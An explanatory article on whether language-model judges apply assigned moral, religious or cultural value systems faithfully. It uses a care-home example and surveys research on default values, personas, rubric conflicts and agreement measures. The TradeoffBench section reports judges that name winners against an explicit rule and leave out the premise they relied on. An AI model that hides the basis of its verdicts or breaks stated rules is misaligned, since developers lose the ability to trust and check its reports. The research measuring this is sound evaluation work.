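# Whether language-model judges faithfully apply value systems other than their own

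## What it means to judge from someone else's values

A language-model judge is a language model that scores answers or chooses the better of two. Developers use judges to compare and train chatbots because a model can grade far more answers than human raters can. Most judges grade for general quality, but a developer can also tell a judge to grade as if it were a conservative, a Buddhist, or a member of a culture other than the one that dominates its training text. Testing is needed to show whether its verdicts match those of the people named. If the judge is used for training, any mismatch affects whose values later models learn.

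### How a judge reaches a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move their ageing mother, who can no longer manage alone, into a care home. The chatbot drafts two answers. In answer A, which stresses autonomy, it tells the user that the decision is theirs, that their job and marriage matter too, and that nobody should feel guilty about choosing professional care. In answer B, which stresses duty to parents, it reminds the user that their mother looked after them when they were helpless, and suggests they first try to take her in or share the work with their siblings, with the care home as a last resort. Both answers are polite, accurate and about the same length.

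A developer gets a verdict by putting the instructions, the user's question and both answers into a single prompt that asks for a letter, "A" or "B", at the end. The prompt in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) is typical. It opens with "You are an impartial judge", lists criteria such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and specifies the verdict's format. The judge may write out its reasoning before the letter, or the developer may skip the reasoning and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word.

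This format is pairwise judging. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists two others, pointwise judging (a score for one answer) and listwise judging (an ordering of several). In the notation of *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a pairwise judge takes a prompt *x* and two responses *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub>, and returns a verdict *c* from a finite set *C*. The set can be just {A, B}, which forces the judge to choose between autonomy and duty, or it can include a tie or an "unclear", which lets the judge avoid choosing.

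The criteria in the prompt don't settle the care-home case. Both answers are correct and coherent, and which is more *helpful* depends on what a person in this position owes a parent. The prompt doesn't cover that.

### From verdicts to training

AI feedback means training a model on a judge's verdicts instead of human ratings. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described a version in *Constitutional AI* that gave the field much of its vocabulary. They worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels for harm. To replace those labels, they wrote 16 principles as part of a constitution, their term for a written list of principles that a judge or model must apply.

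To collect AI feedback, the researchers had a model produce two answers to each prompt from a set designed to provoke harmful replies. The judge then saw the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers recorded the judge's probabilities for the two options instead of only the letter it chose, so the data showed when a preference was narrow, such as 0.55 to 0.45. They collected 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture to assign a single number to any answer. Reinforcement learning then used these numbers as rewards, adjusting the assistant towards answers that scored higher.

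At this stage the constitution is only text in the judge's prompt. The assistant learns from the judge's verdicts, so if the judge misapplies a principle, the wrong verdict enters the training data with nothing to distinguish it from a correct one.

Some developers skip the dataset and use the judge's verdicts directly as rewards. In the pairwise experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model being trained writes a group of answers to the same question, and the judge compares them. Each answer's reward is its average win rate against the rest of the group, so an answer that beats two of three others gets a reward of two thirds. Training this way took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge.

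Constitutions have also changed since 2022. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company has replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Default values

A judge whose prompt specifies no values will still rank two responses. Its default values are the priorities its verdicts show in that condition. Bai and colleagues write that developers of any AI system cannot avoid choosing principles to govern it, "even if they remain hidden or implicit".

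Some of these priorities are present before a model receives any instruction about values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models (also called preference models) built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. In one pair that a single developer had trained on identical preference data, the Gemma version ranked variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest. The same split appeared in the underlying language models before any preference training. The effect is of medium size (Cohen's *d* of 0.40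 to 0.43), and one-word answers are very different from advice about a parent. But because that pair shared the same preference data, it is hard to explain the difference without the base model playing some part.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives the clearest picture of which way models' defaults lean on moral questions. It uses moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral intuition as resting on care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis asked 21 models from six providers to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Most of the scenes show a breach of a single foundation. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes in an earlier survey. On average, the models rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as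 more serious than the Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, which includes a scene where an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

Kirgis plots the gaps between models and people without stating them as numbers. The models roughly reproduce the human ordering of the foundations, so giving loyalty less weight than people do does not mean they think disloyalty is fine. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) gives numbers, on a different measure that runs from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 1.0 point below the human baseline on care and 3.1 below on loyalty; for Llama 3.1 70B the shortfalls were 8.5 and 13.8. Relative to people, all five models scored lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity than on care and fairness. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above people on care. The two studies therefore agree that models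 underweight loyalty, authority and sanctity, but agree much less on whether they overweight care.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how newer models behave. Kirgis found that larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline, which gives no reason to expect scale alone to remove the tilt. The study's design does not identify a cause. One hypothesis in the paper is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

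Rating a text is similar to judging it, but not quite the same task. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the spread of their ratings with that of human annotators. With no profile in the prompt, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the match to White and to Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. These gaps are modest, and the ratings concern tone more than morality, but they show that models given no perspective to adopt still rate texts more like some groups than others.

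These results suggest that a judge would lean towards answer A in the care-home pair by default. Autonomy is close to the liberty foundation, while duty to parents draws on loyalty and authority. The developer's stated intentions can also support this lean. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the model should respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. But the lean is inferred from related results, and a judge could just as well prefer B out of care for the mother.

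### Assigning a standpoint

A standpoint is the moral, religious, political or cultural value system that a developer assigns to a judge. A value-conditioned judge is one instructed to rate from an assigned standpoint. Formally, it only receives one more input, the standpoint *a*, alongside *x*, *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub>.

From a liberal individualist standpoint, A is the better answer on the care home, because adults may set the terms of their own lives and guilt is a poor reason for a decision. From a Confucian standpoint, B is better, because caring for one's parents is among a person's first duties, and B starts from that duty while A treats it as one preference among several. A judge could reach either ranking with the facts right and after reading both answers properly.

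Models do respond to labels of this kind. When *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) assigned political personas to a model, the conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the liberal ones to care and fairness. This was role-play, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. The differences were in the expected direction, but they don't show that the conservative personas matched the views of actual conservatives.

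A judge with the Confucian standpoint can go wrong in several ways:

- Drift: the judge picks A anyway, because its default values decide the matter.
- Refusal: the judge declines to rank the answers, perhaps on the ground that family decisions are personal.
- Caricature: the judge rewards whichever answer demands the most sacrifice, including answers that most Confucians would find absurd.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give the usual classification of how a model might handle human disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of opinions that a public finds acceptable, presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model gives responses that "faithfully reflect" a specified perspective, which they define as being consistent with the perspective or following from it. A distributionally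 pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

In the care-home example, an Overton-pluralistic system would present the case for A and the case for B. A distributional system would choose A 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the population did. A value-conditioned judge is a steerable model, so it should choose B when given the Confucian standpoint. Overton pluralism suits a judge poorly because a judge has to reach a verdict, and if it declared a tie on every contested pair, the model being trained would learn nothing from those pairs.

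Success on one of these goals does not guarantee success on another. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses them. Overall the model still chooses A half the time, as the population does, but it gets both groups badly wrong. Wu and Bodhwani also argue that a changed output does not prove fidelity, because a model can react to a label by drawing on stereotypes. Occhipinti and colleagues found that assigning demographic profiles moved ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of the minority groups named in the prompt. A demographic profile is cruder than a value system, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it does show that naming a group can't be assumed to be enough.

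### Predicting, applying and endorsing

"Judge this as a Confucian would" can mean at least two tasks. The judge might have to predict which answer most Confucians would choose, or apply a written statement of Confucian ethics, supplied by the developer, to decide which answer fits it better. People often confuse both with a third task, in which the developer simply asks which answer is better and the judge's reply amounts to an endorsement.

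Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between the roles of human annotators, whose ratings train models. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to new cases ("Which best fits company policy?"). They may give evidence, including evidence of what their community believes ("Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"). Or they may hold authority, so that their choice counts because of who they are. A language-model judge that predicts a community's views is like an annotator giving evidence, and one that applies a text is like an annotator extending the designers' judgments. Authority has no obvious counterpart in a judge, because on Coyne's account it depends on random or representative selection from the population, and a language model is not a sample of the population.

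People commonly apply values they don't hold. A meat-eater can tell a vegetarian friend "you shouldn't eat that, there's bacon in it" without accepting vegetarianism. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such remarks detached statements. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, analyses them as conditionals in which the "ought" governs the whole: it ought to be that, if you hold to vegetarianism, you leave the dish alone. Philosophers dispute whether Raz's notion is sound, but the conditional form suits a value-conditioned verdict well: *if* one holds this standpoint, B is better. Askell and colleagues similarly allow Claude to explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, since the framework is clear from context and their honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. This is what Anthropic intends, and how models behave when the framework is a contested morality needs separate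 testing. The "if" also tends to get lost later, since a preference dataset that stores only "B is better" will train a model to favour B unconditionally.

Predicting what believers would choose and applying their written code give different answers when the believers don't follow the code. Suppose a code says that children must keep their parents at home (B), but most people who profess it would choose A after trying B. A judge predicting their choice should answer A, while a judge applying the code should answer B. The two tasks can also call for different kinds of answer because, as Sorensen and colleagues observe, an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while a population may be divided.

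Matching verdicts are also not enough to tell which task a judge performed. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models applying organisations' decision policies. In one domain, the models' outputs were similarly accurate even though their decision processes differed widely in how closely they followed the policy. Similarly, a judge could choose B on the care-home pair because it weighed filial duty, or because it has learned to associate the word "Confucian" with the answer that mentions siblings. Judges using these two methods would disagree on a pair where the dutiful choice is the care home, for example because the mother needs nursing that her children cannot give.

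## Describing the value system to the judge

A developer describes the value system to the judge in its prompt. The shortest description is a label such as "Confucian". The developer can also describe a person who holds the values, list the principles, assign numbers to them, or include verdicts that Confucians have already given. Each of these forms leaves something out, which the judge has to fill in.

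| Form | Wording for the care-home pair | What the judge must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Judge as a Confucian would." | What Confucians value, and which Confucians the developer means |
| Demographic persona | "Judge as Mrs Lin would: 58, married, from Taipei, Confucian." | The step from these traits to a view on care homes |
| List of principles | "Honour your duty to your parents. Keep the household in harmony." | Which principle wins when they conflict |
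| Numeric weights | "Duty to parents 0.7, household harmony 0.3." | How well each answer serves each principle |
| Example verdicts | Ten earlier pairs, each with the answer that Confucians chose | The rule behind the choices |

The label leaves the widest gap. "Confucian" covers both a scholar who treats the classics as binding and a family that tends the ancestors' graves once a year, and they may well disagree about care homes. Weights look the most complete, but a judge told to give duty 0.7 still has to decide how dutiful answer A is. (Researchers can also fit weights, or a whole persona, to people's recorded choices instead of writing them by hand.)

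### Personas

Researchers who build personalised chatbots often evaluate them with a judge whose prompt includes a persona. To test how accurate such judges are, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave a model a question, two responses and a profile of a real person. They asked it which response that person would prefer and compared its answer with the person's own choice.

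GPT-4 did best of the four models, averaging 72.5% agreement across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The average overstates how well it did because it includes a score of 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts where one of the two options openly matched the profile. GPT-4 scored 72.8% on PRISM, in which people from 75 countries chose between chatbot answers; 63.5% on OpinionQA, which uses survey questions put to Americans; and 59.1% on people's reactions to upsetting news stories.

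The PRISM task is the closest to what a value-conditioned judge does, and most of the profile seems to have made no difference there. GPT-4 matched 720 of 991 choices (72.7%) with the full profile and 723 of 995 (72.7%) with religion as the only trait. Dong and colleagues suggest that one PRISM answer is often plainly better for any reader. If so, a judge could ignore the persona and still score well. On OpinionQA, where the model predicts survey answers rather than judging chatbot responses, reducing the profile to religion lowered agreement from 63.4% to 58.8%.

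The paper attributes the weak results to "persona sparsity": the profile often lacks the facts that would settle the question. A judge can't tell from Mrs Lin's age and home town whether she would put her mother in a care home. As a remedy, the researchers had the model state its confidence from 1 to 100 and counted 80 and above as high. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was right in 80.4% of its high-confidence verdicts and 60.2% of the others. But only 480 of 3,015 verdicts were high-confidence, and when religion was the only trait given, only 10 were, of which 4 were right. The filter didn't help with GPT-3.5, whose high-confidence verdicts on the same questions were no more accurate than its others. A developer who used such a filter to collect training data would lose most of the pairs, and probably the contested ones first.

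Human readers had the same trouble. For 300 of the OpinionQA cases, three crowdworkers read each profile and guessed the person's answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles limited accuracy more than the model did. Newer models may infer more from a profile than GPT-4 did in 2024, but they can't recover facts missing from the profile, and their inferences may lean towards majority groups, as they did in the experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues.

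### Principles without priorities

With a list of principles, the judge no longer has to guess what a group believes, but it does have to deal with conflicts between the principles. For the two principles in the table, answer B better serves duty to parents, while answer A, which reminds the user that their marriage matters, arguably does more for household harmony. The list doesn't rank the two principles, so it doesn't determine which answer is better.

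*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise condition for a rubric to support a winner. It represents a comparison of answers A and B as a vector *x* with one entry per criterion. With simple pass-or-fail criteria, the entry is +1 if the criterion favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. A weighting gives each criterion a share of the total, and A wins under that weighting if the weighted sum of the entries is above zero. The rubric supports a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting it allows.

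In the care-home pair, if duty has weight *w* and harmony has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sum is (1 − *w*) − *w*, or 1 − 2*w*. A wins when *w* is below 0.5, because the sum is positive, and B wins when *w* is above 0.5. An unranked list of values allows either weighting, so it doesn't determine which answer should win. If the developer adds that duty always carries at least 0.6 of the weight, the sum is at most −0.2, and B wins under every remaining weighting. The developer can therefore settle the comparison with a rough priority, without having to defend an exact weight.

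Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without declaring the extra premise it needed. The term refers only to the judge's output, not to what happens inside the model. To measure it, they built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting units. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: it should be correct, complete, in the right format and short enough, and it should contain a required word. The criteria conflict in 1,345 of the pairs.

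In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves, so they had no text to misread. The prompt told them to return "underdetermined" for every conflict and explicitly forbade them to infer weights or priorities or to go by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, still named a winner in 9% (Mistral Small 24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts. All six correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict, so they had understood the format and the rest of the rule.

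The researchers then swapped the two answers and reran the test. Many verdicts changed with the order. On 766 pairs, for example, GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer was labeled A in both runs. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and in all of them it chose the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding by majority.

If judges count criteria, the way a developer divides up a list of principles affects how much weight each value gets. A list with three principles about family duty and one about personal choice could give duty three times as much weight as choice, even if the developer didn't intend that.

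The six models did worse with an ordinary prompt. When the researchers dropped the rule and asked only which answer was better overall, with a tie allowed, the models named a winner in 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts. The usual judge prompt, which lists criteria without ranking them, is closer to this version than to the strict one.

Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Three models with reasoning on, again working from lists of criteria, broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning helps only if the prompt contains a rule. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, the actual text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the rule in the prompt, it named no winner in any of the 400 judgments. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified but still allowed "underdetermined" as an answer, it named 176 winners. In 119 of these, or 29.8% of the 400,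 it gave no premise for the trade-off, so a developer could not tell from the output that it had made one. When the criteria were unevenly split and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, it always sided with the majority. It named a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, and in 96% of those with four against one.

The same model disclosed its reasons more often when it compared real chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, leaving the premise out of only 6 of its 36 verdicts on conflicts. But on pairs where four human raters all agreed on how the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments with the strict rule in the prompt, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Both models had followed the rule, but they had scored the individual criteria differently from the raters and found no conflict. Similarly, a judge could put duty first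 and still pick answer A because it rates professional care as the more dutiful choice.

People also differ in how they score answers on the same criteria. Pan and colleagues took cases where a rater's own scores on the criteria clearly favored one answer, and replaced those scores with the average from three other raters. The answer favored by the scores then differed from the rater's overall choice in 28.8% of cases, up from 0.6%. Two Confucians can therefore hold the same principles in the same order of priority and still choose different answers.

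TradeoffBench uses artificial tasks and criteria about the quality of answers, so applying its results to moral values is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the main test, where the criteria had no names and the subject matter couldn't have affected the verdicts. But a judge given moral principles also has default values about which of them should win, and it may use those defaults to settle conflicts instead of counting.

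### Stating a priority or showing examples

Models respond to a stated priority. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 short dilemmas, each between two values. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and must either urge him to confess or keep his secret. The researchers recorded each model's choice, then either told the model that the value it had not favoured was more important or showed it one, five or ten examples of choices that favoured that value.

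Stating the priority explicitly reversed between 71% and 85% of the original choices among the five most responsive models. The best result with examples was 44%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reversed 83% of its choices when told the priority. With a single example, it reversed only 14%, and going from five examples to ten brought no reliable gain across models. These models date from 2024 and were choosing actions, not judging answers, so the evidence is indirect.

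Compliance also varied with the values at stake. It was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with loyalty, but only about 60% when the individual conflicted with the community, a conflict closer to the care-home case. Without instructions, the models chose the community over the individual 72% of the time. This is some reason to doubt that a judge would favour answer A by default, although a family is an unusual kind of community.

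Examples are harder to use because the judge has to work out what they have in common. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to courts, which reason from precedents as well as rules, and points out that several rules may fit the same precedents. Ten verdicts that favor the more filial answer fit the rule "duty to parents comes first", but they may fit "prefer the answer that mentions siblings" equally well.

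A developer can instead turn the examples into principles and give those to the judge. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) automates this. A model reads each pair with its verdict and proposes rules that might explain the choice. The method merges similar rules, tests each one against the recorded verdicts, and keeps the few that predict them best as a constitution. A judge then uses this constitution to try to reproduce verdicts it hasn't seen.

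The hardest test used human preferences that the researchers had reversed, so that the worse answer counted as the right one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed preferences without a constitution and 66% with one learned from 65 examples. GPT-3.5's agreement rose only from 36% to 39% with constitutions that GPT-4o had written. So a capable model can apply principles that run against its defaults, though GPT-4o was still wrong about a third of the time. Its agreement was 70% when near-duplicate principles were left in the constitution. That difference is within the spread between runs, but Findeis and colleagues suspect that repetition helps to overcome a model's own leanings, which would fit the vote-counting in TradeoffBench.

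Principles learned this way may not be about values. The researchers also built constitutions for two groups of PRISM users from different regions. A judge using the first group's constitution matched 77% of that group's choices but only 38% of the other group's. With no constitution, the judge matched 58% of the first group's choices. But the first constitution's main theme was conciseness, while the other group's rules often favored more detail. The researchers had only 30 and 80 pairs for the two groups, too few to hold any back for testing.

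A rater's past choices can also supply the missing priorities. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices per rater to narrow down that rater's weights, which settled 110 more comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the method got 16 of them wrong (15%), compared with an error rate of 0.7% where the criteria didn't conflict. On another dataset, they set the limits by hand, allowing each of four criteria between 0.20 and 0.40 of the weight. This settled 756 more comparisons with an error rate of 3.9%, compared with 0.9% where the criteria didn't conflict. Stating a priority shows what the judge is assuming, but the developer still has to check that assumption against people who hold the values.

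### When the principles don't apply

Some pairs fall outside the principles altogether, as when a judge has to apply a list about family duty to two sets of instructions for mending a bicycle. The judge prompts in *Inverse Constitutional AI* include an instruction to choose at random if the rules don't apply. A stricter version, for comparing individual users and groups, adds that the judge must not follow its own opinion. Findeis and colleagues write that the first version relies on the model's learned knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution, even though it too includes the random-choice instruction. Evidently they didn't expect that instruction alone to keep out the model's defaults.

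Models may also be bad at choosing at random. When equal numbers of criteria favoured each answer in TradeoffBench, four of the six judges sometimes named a winner anyway, and it was always the answer labelled A. A separate verdict such as "not covered" is safer, and lets the developer leave the pair out of the training data or have people judge it.

### Writing the description

These findings suggest describing the value system in four parts. The wording below is for the Confucian judge, and a developer would need to test it like any other prompt.

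1. Write down the principles as statements about what a good answer does. "A good answer treats care for one's parents as a duty and looks first for ways the family can provide it." "A good answer protects harmony between spouses and among siblings." Merge any that overlap, since the judge may count them as separate votes.
2. Rank the principles that could conflict. "Duty to parents outweighs household harmony, unless the parent needs nursing that the family cannot give." If nothing may outweigh a principle, give it a rule of its own, because a weighted sum always lets enough of one good make up for the loss of another. Have the judge name the priority it relied on, so that a verdict without one stands out.
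3. Set the scope. "Apply these principles to advice about family obligations, and to nothing else." This part should also tell the judge whether to apply the text as written or to predict what a particular group of Confucians would choose.
4. Say what to do when the principles run out. "If no principle favours either answer, or if two conflict and no priority settles it, reply 'not covered'. Do not use your own preferences."

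The "not covered" pairs show where the description is incomplete. Caputo, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, says that when existing rules don't settle a case, a court balances the competing interests and gives reasons, which guide later decisions. A developer can do much the same by asking people who hold the standpoint which answer in each uncovered pair is better and why, then adding the reason to the list of priorities.

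## Deciding whose verdicts count as faithful

To find out whether a judge follows the Confucian description, a developer has to compare its verdicts with those of a group of people, called the reference pool. For the care-home pair, the pool could be families in Taipei or scholars of the Confucian classics. If most of the families choose A and most of the scholars choose B, a verdict of A will be faithful to the first pool and unfaithful to the second.

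### Four kinds of reference

The most direct reference is the ratings of a standpoint's members, the people who hold it. The developer shows them the same pairs the judge sees and records their choices, which also show how much members disagree. But it is hard to decide who counts as a member. Many people live by Confucian family norms without calling themselves Confucian, and a survey that recruits by self-description will miss them. Members may also base their answers on something other than the standpoint, such as their politics or their own experience of nursing a parent.

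Recognised authorities, such as clergy, jurists or scholars, usually know the tradition better than ordinary members do and can explain their verdicts. Their verdicts work well as a standard for a tradition with an accepted hierarchy, like Catholicism. Where a tradition has rival schools, picking the authorities means taking a side. Authorities' verdicts may also be far from what ordinary members think.

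Canonical texts are public, so anyone can check a verdict against them, but they rarely cover the case at hand. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that feeding one's parents is not enough without reverence, since people feed their dogs and horses too. That could count against putting a parent in a care home, or against a son who keeps his mother at home but resents her. Somebody has to interpret the passage, and the reference verdict then depends on that person's reading. If the developer has a language model interpret it, the reference verdict may contain the same mistakes as the judge's.

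Recorded behaviour, such as votes, donations or the share of families who use care homes, doesn't depend on what people say about themselves, and it can include factions that no survey reached. But behaviour has causes other than values. A family may use a care home because nobody can afford to stop working, and still think B is the better advice. Votes are also hard to interpret, since each one covers many issues at once.

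Whose verdicts should serve as the standard depends partly on the judge's task. Predictions of what Confucians would choose need to be checked against Confucians' own ratings. A judge that applies a written code needs to be checked against the verdicts of people who have applied the same code to the same pairs, whether or not they live by it.

A developer can also avoid disagreement within the pool by reducing it to one person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, took 2,830 questions, each with its user's own criteria for a good answer. For each question, they generated one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. By default, the models did not see the user's profile. Ma and colleagues attribute the models' above-chance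 scores to overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like, much as Dong and colleagues explained their PRISM results.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement overstates how well a judge does, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a Confucian reader agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each picks the more dutiful answer 70 times. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

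When the labels have an order, such as "yes", "partly" and "no", weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The common quadratic version penalises a "yes" against a "no" four times as much as a "yes" against a "partly".

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be computed for any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each rater rates only some of the pairs.

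### Why disagreement in the pool limits the judge

No judge can agree with everyone in a divided pool. Suppose that in every pair 70% of Confucians prefer one answer, which is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, and that they decide independently. An ideal judge would always name the answer that most Confucians prefer. It would get these scores:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
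| One member with another member | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ideal judge with one member | 70% | 0.40 |
| Ideal judge with the majority of a five-member panel | 84% | 0.67 |

The highest agreement rate any judge could reach with individual members here is 70%, even though that looks mediocre. When judges are scored against the majority vote of five-member panels, even the ideal judge is marked wrong on 16% of pairs, because a small panel's majority sometimes differs from that of the full group.

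The table also shows why a developer shouldn't compare how closely a judge agrees with a majority to how closely two individuals agree with each other. The judge would look better than the members just because a majority's verdicts vary less than one person's. A fairer comparison would, for each member, score both that member and the judge against the majority of the other members.

### Judges and annotators in 12 countries

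For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) needed a judge that could detect six risky behaviours, including political bias and implicit stereotyping, in conversations set in different countries. To choose one, they recruited 60 annotators, five from each of 12 countries. Each annotator read 31 short scenes written for their own country and said whether the AI showed the behaviour, partly showed it, or didn't, which gave 1,860 labels. In one scene, about a folk illness in the Philippines called *usog*, the chatbot rejects the belief but agrees to log a visit alongside the symptoms. The annotators had to decide whether that still supports the belief.

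The scenes tested 11 questions about what counts as each behaviour, and the majority labels were the same in all 12 countries on only one. For example, when a scene invoked a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the AI was stereotyping, while the majority label in the other countries was "partly" or "no".

Annotators also disagreed with others from their own country. Weighted kappa within countries was 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. With agreement that low, five different French annotators might well have produced different majorities. The scenes varied by country, so some of the differences between cultures may come from the scenes instead.

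Of the four judges tested, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the majority labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and matched the majority in 67.7% of cases. Because these scores measure agreement with majorities, while the 0.28 measures agreement between individual annotators, they don't show that the judges understood the cultures better than the annotators did. The judges did best in the countries where annotators agreed most with each other, so low scores elsewhere may partly reflect disagreement among the annotators.

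Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did, as if the judges were applying one typical view everywhere. This is their most relevant finding about judges that ignore culture, but they give more prominence to a result from using the whole system to test other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the test specified no culture, and averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. But the researchers added culture to both the test conversations and the evaluation, so the 6.06-point gap can't be attributed to the judge.

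### Finding cultural errors in long answers

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges detect the problems that local readers notice. The researchers collected 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice that language models had written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. These answers were in English and in each country's main language. For each answer, two native speakers, from a group of 44, and two models independently marked passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. Native speakers then checked the marked passages, and the researchers kept only the 7,470 that every checker accepted.

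Some of the errors were plain mistakes of fact or grammar. Others depended on what something means to local readers. In one story set in Indonesia, the scent of jasmine is a sign of peace, but Indonesian readers associate it with death and spirits.

The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors and scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that are real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the model flags). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.51. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that the human annotators had found themselves. Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for factual mistakes about a culture, but only from 0.19 to 0.31 for missing cultural context, such as a list of Indonesia's official religions that leaves out Confucianism.

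Definitions and examples of each error type helped only slightly. They raised Gemma 4 31B's recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52.

Native speakers accepted between 64% and 87% of the passages that a fellow annotator had marked, depending on the country and language, so even two readers from the same country often disagreed about what was wrong. They accepted more of the passages marked by the two models, between 84% and 93%, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured precision was only 0.46. One likely reason is that the list of errors is incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge, so finding a real error that nobody had marked lowers a judge's measured precision. People may also be inclined to accept an error once someone has pointed it out and explained it. The recall figures are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the judges than the precision figures are.

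*JuICE* measures cultural knowledge, and a judge with plenty of it could still rank answers by its default values. But a judge that misses the cultural meaning of jasmine will also struggle to predict which story an Indonesian reader would prefer.

### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed another standard in a 2011 post on Econlib. In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if a human questioner can't reliably tell it from a person. In Caplan's version, an outsider passes if believers can't tell them from a fellow believer. He offered to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal.

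The test is attractive for value-conditioned judges because people who hold the values decide whether the judge passes. The judge must understand the values but need not believe in them. A developer could have the judge explain its verdict on the care-home pair, mix the explanation with others written by Confucians, and ask Confucian readers to identify the judge's.

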